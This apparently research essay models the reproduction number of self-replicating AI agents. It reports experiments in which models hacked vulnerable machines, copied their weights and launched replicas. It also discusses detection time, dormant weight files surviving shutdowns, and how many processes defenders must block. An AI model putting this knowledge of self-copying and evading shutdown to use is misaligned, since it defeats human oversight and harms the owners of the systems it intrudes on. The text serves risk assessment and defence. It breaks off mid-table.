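Pan et al. and Zhang et al. both exclude copying by people. This makes sense in a test of what an AI system can do unaided, but many running instances exist because a person started them. Whether a model of spread should count those instances as offspring is a separate question.

Godfrey-Smith starts from three criteria for reproduction. There must be a new individual, it must exist mainly because of particular earlier individuals, and it must be of broadly the same kind as they are. None of these requires the parent to build the offspring itself. A retrovirus such as HIV, for example, relies on the cell it infects to make its offspring. Godfrey-Smith calls things that depend on outside machinery in this way "scaffolded reproducers".

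The philosopher James Griesemer holds that offspring must contain material from their parents. Copied software would fail this condition, because copying writes a new file on another disk. Godfrey-Smith's main counterexample is retroviruses, which have offspring and evolve without passing on any material. Griesemer addresses this counterexample in *Scaffolded Development* (2013).

Growers have propagated the champagne grape Pinot meunier from cuttings for hundreds of years. People do the cutting and planting, but every vine still has a parent vine. By the same reasoning, if an engineer copies a working agent from one machine to another, the new agent is the offspring of the old one.

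Recruitment is a more doubtful case of reproduction. Godfrey-Smith discusses prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins of the same type misfold. A prion changes something that already exists, and he thinks it is very dubious to call this reproduction. An AI system that persuades an existing system to join it does much the same. Crawley and Tanaka still have good reason to count the recruit, because they want to know how many systems are taking part.

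The mathematics depends on whether the number of running instances affects the number of human launches. In an invented example, people launch 10 instances a day from a public download, however many are already running. Each instance runs for five days on average and launches 0.1 copies a day by itself, so the instances' own R is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The population settles at 100. At that size, 20 instances stop each day, people launch 10, and the running instances launch another 10.

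If we credited all 20 launches to the running instances, each would have 0.2 offspring a day, and R would be 0.2 × 5 = 1. We would get the same R for any steady population, whatever the instances did, because launches and stops have to balance. The population would die out if people stopped launching new instances, even though an R of 1 would suggest that it replaces itself.

Launches that do not depend on the existing population are imports and should not count towards R. But if people copy an agent because they have seen it working elsewhere, more running agents lead to more launches. These launches should count towards R, just as a vine grown from a cutting counts as offspring of the original vine. A modeller can report R both with and without human copying.

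### From separate skills to a complete cycle

Early evaluations tested parts of replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divided the ability to replicate into four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing them on other computers and staying there for long periods. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on only about 7 per cent of tries would meet it if the tries are independent. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

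The main test of a complete cycle came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single instruction to gain access to a second machine, copy its own weights and harness there, and start the copy. They deliberately gave the second machine a weakness and ran over 1,000 trials in total. The results here are for open-weight models, which copied their own weights; the Claude and GPT models in the study installed Qwen weights instead.

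Air and colleagues use two criteria for a successful run. The looser criterion requires only that the replica answer requests. The stricter one also requires the replica to start an agent that tries to copy itself to the next machine. They call each step from one machine to the next a hop.

Qwen3.5-122B succeeded on the first hop, by the looser criterion, in 9 of the 47 runs (19 per cent) in which it did not refuse the task. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller and newer model, succeeded in 16 of 48 (33 per cent). Qwen3.6-35B succeeded in 4 of 31 runs and Qwen3.5-35B in none of 25.

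For Qwen3.5-122B, Air and colleagues also report the later hops in detail:

| Qwen3.5-122B | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 124 | 114 | 421 |
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Full access to the target | 30 | 107 | 90 |
| Weights transferred | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| Model server started | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Replica answering | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Success rate, excluding refusals | 19% | 9% | 6% |
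| Success rate, all runs | 7% | 9% | 1% |

Copies do not seem to get worse with each generation, even though the success rate fell over the three hops. The share of runs without a refusal that produced an answering replica was 19 per cent on the first hop, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. Almost all of this drop came after the agents had transferred the weights, which they did in 19, 19 and 17 per cent of those runs. All nine transfers on the first hop led to an answering replica, compared with 10 of 22 on the second and 6 of 16 on the third.

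The targets also differed between hops, so the setting changed along with the generation. According to the paper's list of milestones, the definition of an "answering" replica in chain runs includes launching the next agent, so the test may have been harder for the later hops. The samples are also small, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 5 to 15 per cent for the second hop and 3 to 13 per cent for the third.

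Refusals are harder to treat, because including them changes the success rate on the third hop by a factor of more than four. An agent that starts up and refuses the task is a running instance without offspring, which is a reason to include it. But each agent passes its instructions to the next, so if refusals depend mainly on the wording, a chain that begins with wording the model accepts may meet few refusals later. Air and colleagues found refusals inconsistent, so the appropriate rate is probably between the two in the table.

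### Who started the next hop?

In most of the later runs, the researchers' software started the agent. The researchers saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed a replica, then restored it and launched the next attempt from there. The software supplied part of the reproductive machinery, as the vine grower does. Because the 114 second-hop runs are repeated attempts from saved copies, they do not represent 114 complete lifetimes.

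In one variant, the researchers did not provide this help, and the helper agent that had set up the replica also launched the next agent on it. Qwen3.5-122B produced a fully responding replica in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, both about 6 per cent. The confidence interval for 2 successes in 32 runs is about 2 to 20 per cent, so it is hard to tell whether removing the help made any difference.

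Qwen3.6-27B also completed a chain of three hops across four machines after a single instruction, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. This chain meets the stricter criterion, as well as Crawley and Tanaka's requirement that a new unit can help to add more. It is weaker evidence about how often such chains succeed. If each hop had the 33 per cent success rate the model achieved on the first target, all three would succeed about once in 27 tries.

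The chain can't show whether R is above 1 either. Each agent had only one target and could have at most one offspring, so R could not exceed 1 even if every agent succeeded.

### Calculating R from the second hop

To get a reproduction number from these results, we need to know how many attempts an agent makes in its lifetime. The experiment does not measure this, so the following calculation uses an invented figure of five.

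On the second hop, agents gained access to the target in 107 of 114 attempts. At that rate, a parent making five attempts would gain access to an average of 5 × 107/114 = 4.7 hosts. By the same calculation, it would produce an average of 0.96 transferred sets of weights, 0.61 model servers and 0.44 answering replicas.

A report that "each agent spreads to 4.7 machines" would be correct in a sense, and alarming. But 4.7 is a number of hosts per replica, and most of those hosts never run a replica that could reach further hosts. As with the malaria example, we have to follow the cycle back to the kind of unit we started with:

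| Starting stage | Answering replicas per unit at this stage | New units at this stage per answering replica | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host with access gained | 10/107 = 0.093 | 4.69 | 0.44 |
| Transferred weights | 10/22 = 0.455 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Model server | 10/14 = 0.714 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Answering replica | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

R is 0.44 from every starting stage. A population of 100 replicas would have about 44 offspring, 19 grandchildren and 8 great-grandchildren, and would soon die out. Someone who took 4.7 for R would expect more than 10,000 great-grandchildren. Taking 0.96 for R is a smaller error but perhaps a more misleading one, because the population would appear to be just below the threshold.

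The calculation treats attempts as independent and assumes that every answering replica can act as a parent. Uncertainty in the success rate also carries over to R. With five attempts, the confidence interval for the second hop corresponds to an R between 0.24 and 0.77.

### Why the success rate is not R

If an agent could make twelve attempts instead of five, the same second-hop success rate would give an R of 1.05, and the population could grow. Break-even, where R is 1, takes 114/10 = 11.4 attempts per lifetime at the second hop. It takes about 5 at the first hop and 16 at the third, or 70 at the third if we include refusals.

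If each success adds one replica, Crawley and Tanaka's condition for growth means that an agent must be more likely to succeed in an attempt than to stop for good after it. With an average of five attempts per lifetime, the chance of stopping after each one is 20 per cent, so the second-hop success rate of 8.8 per cent is too low for growth.

Five may be far too low. Air and colleagues cite a median time of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. At the pace of their tests, an agent could make more than 200 attempts in that time, and with unlimited targets R would be around 20. They also note that failures after the copying began typically came from time limits or the agent running out of room for text. Agents with more time and a better harness would presumably succeed more often.

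But an agent that is copying itself may not survive as long as the median intruder. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and sending that much data across a company's network would be very conspicuous, argues Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part in the study and is quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. On the second hop, 12 of the 22 transfers did not produce a replica that responded, so an agent would often take this risk for nothing. Because attempts to copy can shorten survival, multiplying a success rate by the lifetime of an ordinary intruder would overstate R.

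Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. In the experiment, the agents knew which machine to approach, and every machine had a deliberate weakness, no defensive layers and enough GPUs to run the model. If only one in ten of the machines an agent tried were suitable (an invented figure), five attempts would give an R of 0.044 instead of 0.44. Each success also uses up a target, so R would fall further as the population grew.

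### Tests since May 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published further experiments on whether small models could copy themselves to cheap internet-connected devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) gives the main result: in a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence.

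The result of eight out of eight machines reached and Palisade's 9 per cent measure different things. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, so none of them could take over directing the copying. Under Crawley and Tanaka's rule, the server and the eight devices would count as one system, and the test would contain no births. The critics cited in The Dispute Index, including the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, also deny that the experiments showed self-replication. Anthropic itself describes the result as an upper bound on real-world success, since the devices had weaker security than normal.

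In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype that does not depend on an outside server in this way. Researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions built a self-spreading program that uses the GPUs of captured machines to run the model that looks for further hosts. The number of units still depends on how the captured machines are used. If each machine runs its own agent, each agent is a new unit, but if the machines pool their computing power to run one agent, the population is still one and that agent has simply become larger or faster.

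Anthropic's researchers also tried such pooling, splitting a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes. The 15 hosts together ran only one instance, which produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. If one replication attempt took 200,000 tokens (an invented figure), this instance would need about six days per attempt. It would have to run undisturbed for about a month to make the five attempts in the earlier calculation.

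## Copied weight files as offspring

A running instance needs a weight file, but the file can sit unused on a disk for years and still work when someone loads it. Copying a file is much easier than getting it to run, so the reproduction number R depends heavily on whether a copied file counts as offspring.

A complete weight file holds everything the model learned in training, so anyone with the file, suitable software and enough computing power can run an exact copy of the model. Qwen3.5-122B, which Air and colleagues used in their experiments, runs on two high-end GPUs that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A copy of the file on an ordinary office computer would be useless until someone moved it to suitable hardware.

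### Birth or stage?

The main reason to count a copied file as a birth is that the file preserves the lineage. If defenders shut down every instance of a stolen model but miss one file, the model can return unchanged. Assessing whether a leaked model can still be withdrawn therefore requires counting all its files, including those that aren't running.

A stored weight file does nothing until someone launches it, which may never happen. Under Crawley and Tanaka's rule, a new unit must be able to help add others, so copying a file is only a stage in producing offspring.

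The results of Air and colleagues show how far apart the two counts can be. (The Claude and GPT models were installing Qwen weights, not their own.)

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Weights on the target | Replica answering | Answering replicas per set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 29 | 12 | 0.41 |
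| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 produced 20 offspring in 47 runs if each copied set of weights counts, and none if only running copies count. The definition also changes how models rank. Claude Opus 4.5 got weights onto the target more often than Qwen3.6-27B did (86 per cent of runs against 56), but it produced a replica that answered about half as often (16 per cent against 33).

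In the experiment, a set of weights that never ran counted as a failed attempt. On a real machine, somebody might launch that dormant copy months later. A modeller can allow for this by treating the file as one stage of a life cycle and asking how long files last and how often someone launches them.

### A seed bank for weight files

Botanists have the same problem with seeds, which can lie in the soil for years before they germinate. Cushing and Diekmann describe a plant population with three stages: seed, seedling and plant. For AI, the seed becomes a stored weight file, the seedling a newly launched copy, and the plant an established instance, meaning one that runs reliably and can make further files. Time passes in fixed periods, such as weeks. The model needs five quantities:

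- f is the average number of new weight files that an established instance makes per period.
- p₁ is the probability that an established instance is still running one period later.
- p₂ is the probability that a stored file survives a period without deletion or damage.
- α₁ is the probability that a person or program launches a surviving file in a given period.
- α₂ is the probability that a launched copy becomes established.

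An established instance makes f/(1 − p₁) files in its lifetime. Let Q be the probability that a new file ever gets as far as a launch. The file must first survive a period. It then either launches, with probability α₁, or stays in storage with the same prospects as before. So Q = p₂[α₁ + (1 − α₁)Q], which rearranges to Q = α₁p₂/[1 − (1 − α₁)p₂]. Multiplying the number of files by Q and by α₂ completes the cycle:

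R = f p₂ α₁ α₂ / [(1 − p₁)(1 − (1 − α₁)p₂)].

The following example uses invented values, with p₁ = 0.5, f = 2, α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.5. The two columns differ only in the survival of stored files.

| | p₂ = 0.9 | p₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Files made by an established instance in its lifetime | 4 | 4 |
| Probability that a file ever reaches a launch | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| R | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| R if copying and launching both count as births | 0.97 | 1.16 |
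| Long-run change in the population per period | −0.8% | +3.8% |

In the first column, each established instance leaves four files, but the population still shrinks because fewer than one in four files leads to another established instance. Cutting the deletion rate from 10 per cent per period to 5 per cent turns decline into growth, even though the agents are no more capable. The population stays the same size when p₂ is about 0.91.

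Most of this reproduction comes from files that are stored for more than one period before they are launched. With p₂ = 0.9, these files contribute 0.77 to R, and files launched in their first period contribute 0.18. If people deleted every file that had not run within one period, R would fall to 0.18.

These two contributions also explain the fourth row of the table. Suppose a modeller counts the copying of a file as one birth and the later launch of a stored file as another. Descent through storage then takes two generations, while a file launched in its first period still takes one. The new reproduction number, λ, satisfies

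λ = 0.18 + 0.77/λ,

which gives 0.97. If λ is 1, the right-hand side is simply 0.18 + 0.77, the ordinary R, so the verdict is the same under either count.

### Launching does not use up the file

A seed that germinates is no longer a seed, so the plant model treats a file as either launched or in storage, never both. Real weight files remain on the disk after someone loads them, but the plant model is still a good description if the file and its instance are lost together, for example because whoever stops the instance also wipes the machine.

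If the file stays behind and can be launched again, it is launched α₁p₂/(1 − p₂) times on average before somebody deletes it. With the values in the first column, this is 0.9 launches instead of 0.47, and R is 1.8 instead of 0.95. The two formulas describe different populations, one shrinking and the other growing, whereas the difference between 0.95 and 0.97 is only a matter of labels. To estimate R for real agents, researchers would need to know what usually happens to the file when an instance stops.

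The difference is greatest for the files that last longest. As p₂ approaches 1, R approaches 2 in the plant model, because each seed can germinate only once, but R rises without limit if launching leaves the file intact.

### When nothing is running

Dormant copies can bring a population back after its last instance stops, and we can use the seed-bank model to calculate how likely this is. Suppose defenders have stopped every instance in the first column and ten files remain. Each file has a 24 per cent chance of eventually leading to an established instance, so the chance that at least one does is about 93 per cent.

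If R is below 1, the population still always dies out eventually, but storage slows the decline. If it shrinks by 0.8 per cent per period, it takes about 80 periods to halve. Once the mix of stages settles, there are about nine stored files for every established instance.

The growing population in the second column has a similar mix. If defenders stopped every established instance at once but missed the files, the later population would be only about 29 per cent smaller than without the shutdown. At a growth rate of 3.8 per cent per period, the shutdown would delay the population's growth by about nine periods.

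### Backups, caches, partial downloads and compressed versions

A backup is a complete copy, but its owner normally launches it only if the original is lost. The simplest approach is to treat the original and the backup as one stored unit with a higher p₂. If each independently survives a period with probability 0.9, and the owner replaces whichever one is missing, the pair disappears only when both are lost in the same period. This raises p₂ from 0.9 to 0.99, and R in the plant model from 0.95 to 1.82. Adding the backup to f as well would count it twice. A backup that other people can take and launch for their own purposes should count as a separate file.

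A cache is a copy that software keeps nearby to avoid fetching the file again. It tends to have a high α₁ and a low p₂, because the software uses it soon and then clears it to make room. A cache on the same host as the instance it serves is best treated as part of that instance's cluster, meaning all the instances and processes that descend from one arrival on one host. A cache that serves many hosts can supply any number of launches, so it fits the version of the model in which launching leaves the file intact.

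Partial downloads are common because publishers often split a large model's weights across several files. An incomplete set will not load properly, so it doesn't count as a birth unless the download later finishes. The modeller can therefore count only completed copies in f. For example, if an instance started 2.5 copies per period and 80 per cent of them finished, f would be 2.

Compressed versions are the hardest case. Quantisation shrinks a model's file by storing each of its numbers less precisely. The result is not an exact copy, but it has had no further training. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, excludes such repackaged uploads from its count of derivatives because they would inflate it. However, theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) advises companies to test quantised versions separately, since they may behave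 differently from the original.

For a model of spread, compression matters mainly if it changes the rate at which a file completes the cycle. At half the precision, the 119 gigabytes of weights for Qwen3.5-122B would shrink to about 60, so one of the two 80-gigabyte GPUs in the experiment could hold them. More hosts could then run the file, although the model might perform worse. Suppose compression raises α₁ from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers α₂ from 0.5 to 0.4 (invented values again), with p₂ still at 0.9. R then rises from 0.95 to 1.03. Because a compressed file can spread more even when the model performs worse, there is good reason to give it a type of its own.

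### When the source is a public file

In the cases discussed so far, every new file came from an earlier unit in the population, but many weight files come from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In most of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent copied the weights from its own host. In a smaller share, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, it downloaded them from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it.

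If an agent sets up a replica with the harness from its own host and weights downloaded from a public file, the replica's parts have different parents. The running instance is the agent's offspring because the agent set it up and its harness came from the agent's host. Its weights descend from the public file. The copy of the weights on the agent's host contributed nothing to them, and the download would have worked just as well if that copy had been damaged.

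If every replica got its weights this way, the public file would be the only parent in the family tree of files. All the other files would have an R of 0. New files would still appear, but their number would depend on how often the public file was copied. Epidemiologists would call this repeated reintroduction, which can keep an infection present in a place where it could not sustain itself.

Descent and reintroduction also differ in what the copies inherit. When agents copy themselves from host to host, any change or damage to one agent's weights passes to all its descendants. A file from the public site has none of these changes, however many hosts the agents have passed through.

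It is better to leave the public file outside the population, count as births only the files that units copy from one another, and report arrivals from the public site separately. If the public file were included as an ordinary unit, its expected number of offspring would have no useful limit, because people rarely delete it and downloading leaves it intact.

Whether a download belongs in R depends on the unit. When a running agent fetches the copy, a modeller who counts instances should include the download, but one who counts files should not. Crawley and Tanaka include such downloads, adding a unit when an agent obtains computing power and deploys an open-weight model on it. Hugging Face already reports tens of millions of requests from coding agents, though many of these are for searches, datasets and other work that creates no new instance.

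### Why downloads are a poor count of births

Download figures are the most visible numbers on the spread of open models. Alibaba said its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face's figures for 2026, published in mid-August, were 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

Other totals for Qwen are very different. theCUBE Research gives about 2 billion for the first seven months of 2026. Lambert and Brand count 942.1 million from November 2023 to March 2026, but they track only about 1,500 leading language models and filtered unexplained spikes out of the older data. These figures cover different dates and sets of models, so they could all be right, but it would be unwise to use any of them in a formula for R.

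Hugging Face can record a download even if no one copies any weights. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for one particular file, by default a small settings file, so that a model split into many files does not count many times. The site also counts requests for information about the file that don't fetch its contents. For GGUF, a format often used for compressed models, it counts every file, so copying a whole collection of versions adds several downloads.

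Many real downloads also replace a copy that has just been deleted. Lambert and Brand point out that bots, automated tests and repeated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models. Suppose a company's test system downloads a model 200 times a day and deletes it after each test. The site records 200 downloads a day, but the company never holds more than a few copies. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 85 per second. Probably few of them were new copies that anyone kept.

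Download counts can also be too low. If a company downloads a model once and loads it onto a thousand servers, Hugging Face would record one download. Its figures also omit copies passed from host to host and downloads from other sites. The number of births can therefore be higher or lower than the number of downloads.

Lambert and Brand find that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use, so download counts are probably a reasonable guide to which model families are popular. But R requires the number of offspring per parent, and a download count gives only the total output of a public source. Downloads are also concentrated in 1.5 per cent of the site's model collections, which account for 99.2 per cent of the total, so an average per public file would describe almost none of the files.

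Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes more detailed logs, available to some paying publishers, in which each request carries a disguised user or network address. A publisher could use these to exclude most repeat downloads and the requests that transferred no weights. The logs would still not show whether anyone launched the file or how many further copies they made.

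## Forked agent processes as offspring

Forking an agent increases the number of running agents without copying a weight file. A coding agent may start dozens of helpers during one task, and all of them may have stopped running an hour later. Counting every helper as offspring would give this agent a very high offspring count, even if none of the helpers reaches another machine.

### How an agent forks

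When a running process forks, the operating system creates a second process with its own identification number and the same contents in memory. Both then continue from the same point in the program. To save space, the system lets them share memory until one of them changes something, then copies only the changed part. Two processes that only read a set of weights can therefore share a single copy.

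In agent products, "fork" has a looser meaning. A controller, the agent in charge of the overall task, requests a subagent from its harness. The harness opens a new conversation with the model, supplies a task and tools, and returns the result to the controller when the subagent finishes. The subagent usually sends its requests to a model already running, so no new weights have to load. It often also runs on the controller's host, with the same credentials and permissions.

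How much a subagent inherits depends on how it starts. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, separates forks from all other subagents. A fork receives the entire conversation so far, along with its parent's model, instructions and tools. Any other subagent starts with a fresh context. The only thing the parent passes on is a written instruction, Anthropic explains, so it has to include any file locations, error messages or decisions that the subagent will need. (The harness usually adds standing project instructions.)

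A fork is therefore a close copy that differs from its parent only in what happens after the split. A fresh subagent resembles its parent less, because it starts from a written brief and may run on a different model. For users with a Claude subscription, Claude Code's built-in subagent for searching code runs on Claude Opus when the main conversation runs on Claude Fable. If each base model is a separate type, a Fable parent then has an Opus child.

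Forks in Claude Code can't start further forks, so if the unit is a forked process, R is 0 no matter how many forks the main conversation starts.

Processes on one host also tend to stop together. Suppose ten processes each have a 10 per cent chance of stopping on a given day. If they stop independently, all ten will stop on the same day about once in ten billion days, but if the 10 per cent is the chance that their shared machine shuts down, they will all stop on one day in ten. The expected number of offspring may be the same in both cases, but a simple branching process assumes independence, so it would greatly overstate the chance of survival for a cluster on a shared machine.

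### How many subagents current products start

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed cautious default limits of six open agent threads and one layer of subagents for the coding agent Codex. It warned that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation. Claude Code allows more, and it can also run a workflow, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes as a script that starts and coordinates many agents. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes a similar feature of the Chinese company's Kimi models, in which one main agent directs the rest.

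| Product | Agents running at once | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex subagents | 6 by default | 1 layer by default |
| Claude Code subagents | 20 by default | 3 layers by default, no limit on the total |
| Claude Code workflows | 16 by default, adjustable up to 256 | 1,000 agents per run |
| Kimi Agent Swarm | Up to 300 | Up to 4,000 workflow steps |

The largest example is a research system that OpenAI ran in September 2026. Its agents were divided into groups and could communicate within their group. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics had about 10,000 agents running at once.

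None of these numbers is a reproduction number. Suppose every agent in Claude Code starts two subagents whenever it can. The main conversation starts 2, they start 4, and those start 8. The process then stops because the subagents have reached the three-layer limit. An observer of the first three generations would estimate R at 2, but this family can't exceed 14 subagents unless the main conversation starts another round.

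Counting starts in a log can also overstate the number of agents. Claude Code can resume a finished subagent with its full history and the same identity. The log will show another run, but resuming only changes the state of an existing agent. The workflow software restarts a stalled agent up to five times, so one assigned task can produce six starts.

Workflows also make parentage harder to define, because Claude writes a script and the script starts the agents. If only agents count as units, then the script, the immediate parent of every agent in the run, is not a unit. The modeller can attribute all the agents to the conversation in which Claude wrote the script, or treat the whole run as one system.

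### When does a helper become a separate unit?

Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its subagents as one system while the subagents work as part of it. They cite several precedents, including models of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that distinguish a compromised machine from one that has joined the network. The rule is easy to apply to a subagent that returns a summary and stops, but harder to apply to one that outlives its controller, moves away or starts doing something else.

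Under some settings in Claude Code, a subagent can finish while a helper it started is still working. The helper then reports to the main conversation. The helper has outlived its immediate parent, but the larger system still exists, so the count stays at one.

The count also stays at one if the main controller stops and a single subagent carries on alone, because there is still only one system. If two subagents carry on separately, there are now two systems, so one birth has occurred. Under the one-system rule, the birth date is the day the controller stopped, even if both subagents had already been running for a week. A modeller who used the subagents' start dates would get the generation time wrong.

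Claude Code has a command that creates a more independent copy, normally by duplicating the whole session as a new background session. The new session keeps running after the user closes the terminal but stops if the machine shuts down. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen that lists each background session in its own row but does not list the subagents inside it. This way of counting is close to Crawley and Tanaka's, except that they would count the new session only if it could help to add more units.

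When a subagent moves to a new host but still takes instructions from the controller, Crawley and Tanaka count one unit spread over two machines. A defender who has to clean both machines would reasonably count two. If the connection then fails and the subagent can continue alone, it starts to act as a separate system, so a network fault can produce offspring. The two systems may become one again when the connection returns.

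A subagent can be counted as a new unit once it has everything it needs to continue without its controller, whether or not it has lost contact. This is more stable than counting by loss of contact, since an unreliable connection could change the count several times a day. Pan and colleagues use a similar test to decide whether a copy is separate.

**A subagent's goals diverge.** Crawley and Tanaka's rule does not mention goals. A fork starts with its parent's whole conversation, so it probably starts with the same goal, while a fresh subagent may misunderstand its brief. But a subagent that does can still be part of the system. In Claude Code, subagents treat messages from the agent that launched them, including mid-task corrections, as directions. A subagent that ignores corrections and launches agents for its own purposes is acting as a separate system. Researchers can check a log for this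 behaviour but would have to infer its goals.

In their own paper, Crawley and Tanaka compare OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents with published tests of at most 16 agents on security-related tasks, and argue that deployed populations are now far larger than tested ones. This treats the 10,000 as a population size, but those agents were coordinating on one problem, so the one-system rule might make them a single unit. The choice matters a great deal in a model where success depends on population size. 10,000 is a fair count if each agent could have continued without the others, but the count should be one if they were all helpers of one controller.

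### Local and global births

A modeller can count both individual processes and whole systems, just as epidemiologists who study households track both people and households. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures II* (Ball, Pellis and Trapman, 2015) reviews a model in which an infected person can infect members of the same household or anyone in the wider population.

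For AI agents, the host takes the place of the household. A local birth adds an instance on the same host, and a global birth starts one on a new host. Let μG be the mean number of global births per instance, and μH the mean number of instances that follow the first arrival on a host. The first arrival and its local descendants form a cluster.

An average cluster contains 1 + μH instances, and each makes μG global births. The mean number of new clusters per cluster is therefore

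R* = μG(1 + μH).

This is the household reproduction number. If all the instances on a host act as one system, this number is also the R that follows from Crawley and Tanaka's rule.

Counting instances requires a decision about who gets credit for the local births. One option is to credit all of them to the arrival. Suppose a generation contains A arrivals and L local instances. The next generation then contains μG(A + L) arrivals and μH A local instances. If both groups grow by the same factor λ in each generation, then λA = μG(A + L) and λL = μH A. Eliminating A and L gives

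λ² − μGλ − μGμH = 0.

The positive solution is R_I, the individual reproduction number.

Another option is to share the credit equally. A cluster has μH local births and 1 + μH instances, so an average instance has μH/(1 + μH) local offspring. Adding its global offspring gives

R_HI = μG + μH/(1 + μH).

Here are the results for invented values, with an average of three later instances on each host:

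| Reproduction number | μG = 0.2 | μG = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| R*, counting clusters | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| R_I, crediting local births to the arrival | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| R_HI, sharing local births equally | 0.95 | 1.05 |

All three equal 1 when μG is 0.25, as the sign theorem requires. Their order reverses at this threshold, with R* the smallest of the three below it and the largest above it. Ball and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens in their model.

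### Why the order reverses at 1

The three numbers describe the same births but divide them into different numbers of generations. R* treats everything on a host as a single generation. R_I puts the arrival in one generation and the local instances in the next. R_HI treats local descent as if it continued through a long series of ever smaller generations.

The effect is easiest to see without clusters. A population that grows by a factor of 1.44 over two generations grows by a factor of 1.2 in each, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. A population that shrinks to 0.64 of its size over two generations shrinks to 0.8 of its size in each. Spreading the same change over more generations brings the growth factor per generation closer to 1, which lowers R in a growing population and raises it in a shrinking one.

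Ball and colleagues make the argument exact. If X is the number of local generations between the arrival and an instance chosen at random from an average cluster, the reproduction number is the value of λ for which the average of 1/λ^(X+1) equals 1/R*. With μG = 0.3, 1/R* is 0.833.

For R*, X is always 0, so λ is 1.2. For R_I, a quarter of the instances are arrivals with X = 0 and the rest have X = 1, so 0.25/λ + 0.75/λ² = 0.833, which gives λ ≈ 1.11. When λ is above 1, larger values of X make 1/λ^(X+1) smaller, so λ has to fall to satisfy the equation. When λ is below 1, larger values of X make that term larger, so λ has to rise.

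This reasoning assumes that every instance makes the same average number of global births, which may be wrong for AI agents because a subagent may have fewer permissions than its controller. Ball and colleagues also discuss a version in which the arrival makes an average of μ̃G global births and each later instance makes μG, which gives R* = μ̃G + μGμH.

Suppose only the controller can reach new hosts, and it does so 1.2 times on average (an invented figure). R* is then 1.2, however many subagents there are. Crediting local births to the arrival also gives 1.2, because the subagents leave no offspring of their own. The one-system rule therefore loses no information about spread if subagents cannot start agents on new hosts, but it may hide something important if they can.

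### Blocking processes or hosts

In the simplest epidemic models, vaccinating a randomly chosen fraction 1 − 1/R0 of individuals with a perfect vaccine is enough to prevent a large outbreak. Ball and colleagues show that in populations with households, that fraction is usually too small. They define R0 as the factor by which infections grow from one generation to the next, counting each secondary case in a household in the generation in which it arises.

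The reason is that a household often contains more than one route to the same person. In an invented example with AI agents, an arrival starts two helpers, and either helper can start a fourth process, of which the host needs only one. The cluster has one arrival, two instances in the next local generation and one in the generation after that, so μH is again 3. With μG = 0.3, R0 is the solution of

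0.3(1/λ + 2/λ² + 1/λ³) = 1,

which is about 1.10. The usual formula says that defenders need to block 8.8 per cent of processes before they can act. But if they block one helper, the other can still start the fourth process. At 8.8 per cent, each cluster leads to 1.02 new clusters on average, and the population keeps growing. Defenders actually have to block about 9.8 per cent. Had the fourth process depended on one particular helper, 8.8 per cent would have been exactly enough.

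The gap is small here because there is only one alternative route. Ball and colleagues prove that, in general, the required fraction lies between 1 − 1/R0 and 1 − 1/R_I, which here is between 8.8 and 9.9 per cent. If only the 4.8 per cent calculated from R_HI were blocked, each cluster would still lead to 1.10 new ones.

For measures that act on whole hosts, the relevant number is R*. Ball and colleagues note that fully vaccinating a fraction 1 − 1/R* of households is enough to prevent an epidemic. Here are the cuts needed in the same invented example:

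| Measure | Cut needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
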